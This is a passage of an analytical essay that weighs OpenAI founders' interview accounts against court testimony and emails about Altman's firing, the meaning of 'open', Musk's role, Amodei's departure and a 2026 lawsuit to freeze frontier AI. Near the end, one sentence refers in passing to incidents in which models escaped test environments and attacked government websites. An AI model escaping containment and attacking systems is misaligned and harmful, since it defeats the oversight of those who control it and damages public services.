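| The board lacked experience, and people under time pressure make poor decisions | Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience | Confirmed |
| The board had shrunk from nine members to six, who could not agree on new ones | Sutskever had been waiting for a majority that was not "obviously friendly" with Altman | Incomplete |
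| Nothing about why the board acted | Sutskever's memo alleged "a consistent pattern of lying" | Incomplete |
| On Saturday two directors phoned about his return | That weekend the board also discussed a merger with Anthropic | Incomplete |
| On Friday he could get few answers from the board | No released record of those conversations | Undecidable |

When Fridman asked whether the firing came from a few conversations that suddenly escalated, Altman's reply about time pressure would have led most listeners to think so. The final steps were hasty, but Sutskever said under oath that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had not thought it feasible until several directors left. Three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, discussed Altman with him, and someone, most likely D'Angelo, then asked him for supporting screenshots. He wrote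 a 52-page memo and sent it by a form of disappearing email. He thought the right action was "termination", and he kept the memo from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

Altman may have left this out because he didn't know it. An outside law firm had investigated the firing before he spoke to Fridman, but the interview doesn't show how much he had learned from the investigation. A popular explanation of the firing at the time was that Sutskever had seen AGI. Altman told Fridman that Sutskever had not, and the released testimony supports him, since Sutskever's complaints were about how Altman treated people.

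The memo is strong evidence of what Sutskever believed and told the directors, but much weaker evidence that Altman lied. Its claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior came from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", though he had not learned any facts that changed his view. Murati has since said in video testimony that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government. Her firsthand testimony supports some of the memo, but no court has decided whether the memo's account of Altman is true.

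Toner told her story on a podcast before she told it in court, so the interview can be checked against later testimony. In May 2024 she said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter and that Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation, according to Fortune (2024). Two years later she testified that the board had acted on a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). The two accounts agree, but both come from Toner. Her testimony shows that she was willing to repeat her account under oath, when lying would have been a crime.

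Sutskever testified at the trial that he changed sides within days, and signed a letter supporting Altman's return, because he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. In his deposition, he described a meeting where OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman. Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission, and Sutskever said his own answer was "definitely 'No'". Altman had told Fridman that the company was very nearly destroyed, so he and Sutskever agree on the danger. Molo tried to find out whether money had also mattered. Sutskever said that he had not been worried about his shares, but his lawyer stopped him from saying what they were worth.

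Records from the time can also mislead historians about a person's loyalties. In October 2023, Toner published an article that praised Anthropic, and Sutskever at one point told Altman he supported removing her from the board. Weeks later he was working with her to remove Altman. A historian who had only a message from that October would have concluded that Sutskever supported Altman.

### What "open" meant

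Interviews prompted the best-known email in the case. On January 2, 2016, Musk forwarded a letter from a sender whose name is redacted. The sender had noticed Musk, Altman and others from OpenAI "doing a lot of interviews recently" in favor of open-sourcing AI, and warned that this could make the world more dangerous.

Sutskever replied to the group within the hour. He argued that if AI suddenly improved very fast, and a safe version was harder to build than an unsafe one, an unscrupulous person with enough computers could build the unsafe version if OpenAI had published everything. He therefore thought it would make sense "to start being less open" as AI came closer. He said the "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

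OpenAI (2024) published this exchange in a blog post to show that Musk had understood the plan, but replaced the end of Sutskever's last sentence with an ellipsis. In the omitted words, Sutskever called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Without them, readers see only a principle about safety and not that openness was also a way to hire people.

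Less than two weeks after the post, Fridman asked Altman what "open" had meant to him at the start and what it meant now. Altman said he would pick a different name if he could go back. He thought the important kind of openness was giving people powerful tools for free, and that OpenAI should open-source some things but not others. The email confirms that the founders had never planned to publish everything forever. Altman's answer is incomplete because he said nothing about recruitment and little about what the word had meant in 2015.

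Less than three months after the email, OpenAI was prepared to tell a journalist that its openness might have limits, so the email doesn't show that it was promising openness in public while secretly planning the opposite. In March 2016, after an interview with Wired, the magazine's fact checker asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted a reply saying that this was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved the reply. The draft doesn't mention hiring, though.

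Altman had raised the idea of a limit even earlier. In June 2015 he told Musk they would have "an ongoing conversation" about what to open-source, and that November he proposed requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

### Why the founders started OpenAI

Altman told Fridman in 2024 that OpenAI's founders "started off just thinking we were going to be a research lab" and had no idea how the technology would develop or that they would ever sell anything. The emails confirm the part about products. They are about salaries, researchers and safety, and the closest they come to a business plan is an argument about legal structure. In February 2016, almost seven years before ChatGPT, Sutskever wrote that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing, and that the field was "doing pretty badly with language".

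The emails contradict the suggestion that the founders wanted only to do research. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop the development of AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals. A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it when the right use wasn't obvious. He suggested Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself.

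Musk's later account of his motive matches the written record better. He told Tucker Carlson in 2023 that he had wanted a counterweight to Google, which owned DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and accused it of having a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought its chance of building a general AI within two or three years was probably above 10%. OpenAI's founders had worried about DeepMind from the first day. Hours before the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone they had hired, and he asked Musk whether to raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

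Altman told Fridman that Musk had wanted "total control" and, as he remembered it, had proposed that Tesla acquire OpenAI. OpenAI's post quotes an email that Musk forwarded in early 2018, suggesting that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". Musk called this "exactly right". The email confirms that he favored OpenAI joining Tesla but doesn't set out terms. OpenAI also says that in late 2017 Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. A later OpenAI post adds that he created a company for this purpose that year.

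In the Fridman interview, Altman leaves out his own ambitions, so a listener would think that only Musk's had worried Sutskever and Brockman. In September 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman, speaking for Brockman too. He told Musk that the proposed structure could give him absolute control of AGI, and told Altman that they didn't understand why being chief executive mattered so much to him.

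Altman also said that if the founders had known what was coming, they would have started as an ordinary company. Musk had suggested something close to that in November 2015, "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", so the founders had considered the alternative at the time. The suggestion is also awkward for Musk, who later sued OpenAI for adding a business to a charity.

### An email that misleads on its own

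In December 2018 Musk wrote to OpenAI, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." Fortune (2024) reported that this and other emails showed he had "endorsed OpenAI's fundraising efforts". Read by itself, the line does sound as if it came from an impatient supporter who wanted OpenAI to be more ambitious.

In his interview with Fridman, Altman said Musk had thought OpenAI was going to fail and had chosen to leave. Musk wrote the email about ten months after leaving, and in the preceding sentence he had said that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough. He was probably telling his former colleagues that they had no chance. Altman was not a neutral witness, since Musk was suing him, but he had no obvious reason to invent this context, because an endorsement from Musk would have helped OpenAI's defense more than a prediction of failure. Whether Musk meant the email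 as an endorsement or a prediction of failure, it shows he knew OpenAI would need far more money than donors had given it.

### Why Amodei left OpenAI

Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and has explained why in several interviews. He told Fridman in November 2024 that he left over how a company goes about building powerful AI, not over the Microsoft deal or selling products, and that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision. He gave a more personal reason in a 2025 interview that The Decoder summarized, saying it wouldn't work to have a boss "whose motivations are not sincere".

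In June 2026 Amodei told Bloomberg's Emily Chang that he had disagreed with OpenAI about safety, but that this alone was not a sufficient reason to leave. In the transcript, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he talks about people who are "not honest" and about "disturbing patterns of behavior". He then asks what the point is of arguing with people "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them". He had made nearly the same point to Fridman, but without mentioning distrust. Business Today (2026) quotes the sentence in the same words, which supports the transcript's wording. But its own summary gives concerns about safety and governance as his reason for leaving, although he had said that disagreements about safety were not enough.

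Amodei's accusation grew harsher each time he repeated it. He may have held back soon after the events, or he may have come to remember them more harshly as the two companies became rivals. The *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) interview also appeared a month after a trial in which Toner described a "pattern of behavior" and Sutskever a "pattern of lying". Amodei's similar phrase could be his own, but a historian can't treat it as independent of theirs.

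Sutskever's memo includes a claim missing from the interview. In a section headed "Dario versus Greg, Ilya", he wrote that Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and he blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. Sutskever testified that his overall sense was that the conditions were unfair and Altman should have refused outright. But he admitted that he didn't know them precisely, and he was not neutral, since he was on the other side of the dispute from Amodei. He also wrote the memo about three years after the event.

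Amodei's account is therefore incomplete about the struggle over who would run research. These records don't show whether he left because OpenAI's leaders were dishonest. He could have wanted more power because he distrusted them, or started to distrust them because they wouldn't give him more power. The memo gives him some support, because Sutskever, his opponent in that dispute, later accused Altman of telling people conflicting things.

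Sutskever testified that on the weekend after Altman's firing, either Toner or Anthropic contacted the other, and Anthropic proposed to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Both Amodeis joined a call with the board and were excited about the idea, but they raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal, while the other directors were much more supportive. Dario Amodei's willingness to return once Altman had gone fits his claim that he objected to particular people, but it also fits a wish to run the company.

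Eddy used her questions to suggest a conflict of interest. Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, whose former head, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei. These connections are a reason to look for better evidence about the merger talks, but they don't show who started the talks.

### What is still missing

Sutskever's lawyer had marked the whole deposition as highly confidential, for lawyers' eyes only, and the public has only excerpts. Sutskever also wrote a critical memo about Brockman. Sutskever's lawyers had a copy but had not given it to Musk's side because, they said, Musk's side had never asked for it. The two sides were still arguing about this when the session ended. Someone who has read only the memo about Altman could easily think that Sutskever blamed Altman alone for OpenAI's problems.

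Sutskever said more than a dozen times in the 27 pages that he didn't remember or recall something. Nearly two years had passed, so much of this was probably honest. Saying he didn't remember was also safe, because a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a witness did remember. Altman's interview has the advantage of having been given only four months after the firing. He could separate Friday night from Saturday morning and Sunday evening, while Sutskever wasn't sure whether he had heard about the merger on Saturday or Sunday.

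The biggest gap in the evidence is between companies, because no comparable lawsuit has made the founding-era files of Anthropic or Google DeepMind public. These emails mainly show DeepMind as OpenAI's founders imagined it, and nobody can check their fears against what Hassabis and Legg were writing to each other at the time. OpenAI's leaders may look more calculating than their rivals only because their private emails are public. A historian comparing the labs should compare interviews with interviews, not Altman's private messages with Hassabis's public remarks.

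### When an interview becomes evidence

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. They were Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. They argue that the companies are breaking California's law against unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or comfort. Claims Journal reported that the nonprofits cited comments by Amodei and Musk that AI could destroy civilization.

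Lawyers can do this because US courts generally let one side use the other side's out-of-court statements against it. A warning on a podcast can help show that a company knew about a danger and went ahead. To prove that the danger is real, the nonprofits would need other evidence, such as the incidents in which models escaped from test environments and attacked government websites.

A quotation can lose its tone when a lawsuit uses it. The complaint says that Altman "announced" in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Altman was half joking when he said this at the Airbnb conference. The complaint includes the second half of the joke, but "announced" makes the remark sound like a considered forecast. It cites a Stanford article from 2024, nine years after the event,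 instead of a recording.

The complaint treats Amodei similarly, citing a Yahoo News article for his estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, gives the other half, a three in four chance that AI goes well. In the Bloomberg interview, Amodei repeated his estimate of 10–25% and said that Anthropic was lowering the risk more than raising it. That claim is his reason for continuing to build AI, so a court would need to hear it too. The court would also need some evidence for the claim, since he has an obvious interest in believing it.

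Leaders can't avoid the problem by calling for restraint. Bot Mutiny notes a separate lawsuit, reported by CBS News, that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Plaintiffs who think the labs have colluded can quote a leader who asked rivals to slow down together, just as the nonprofits can quote one who warned about AI and kept building it.
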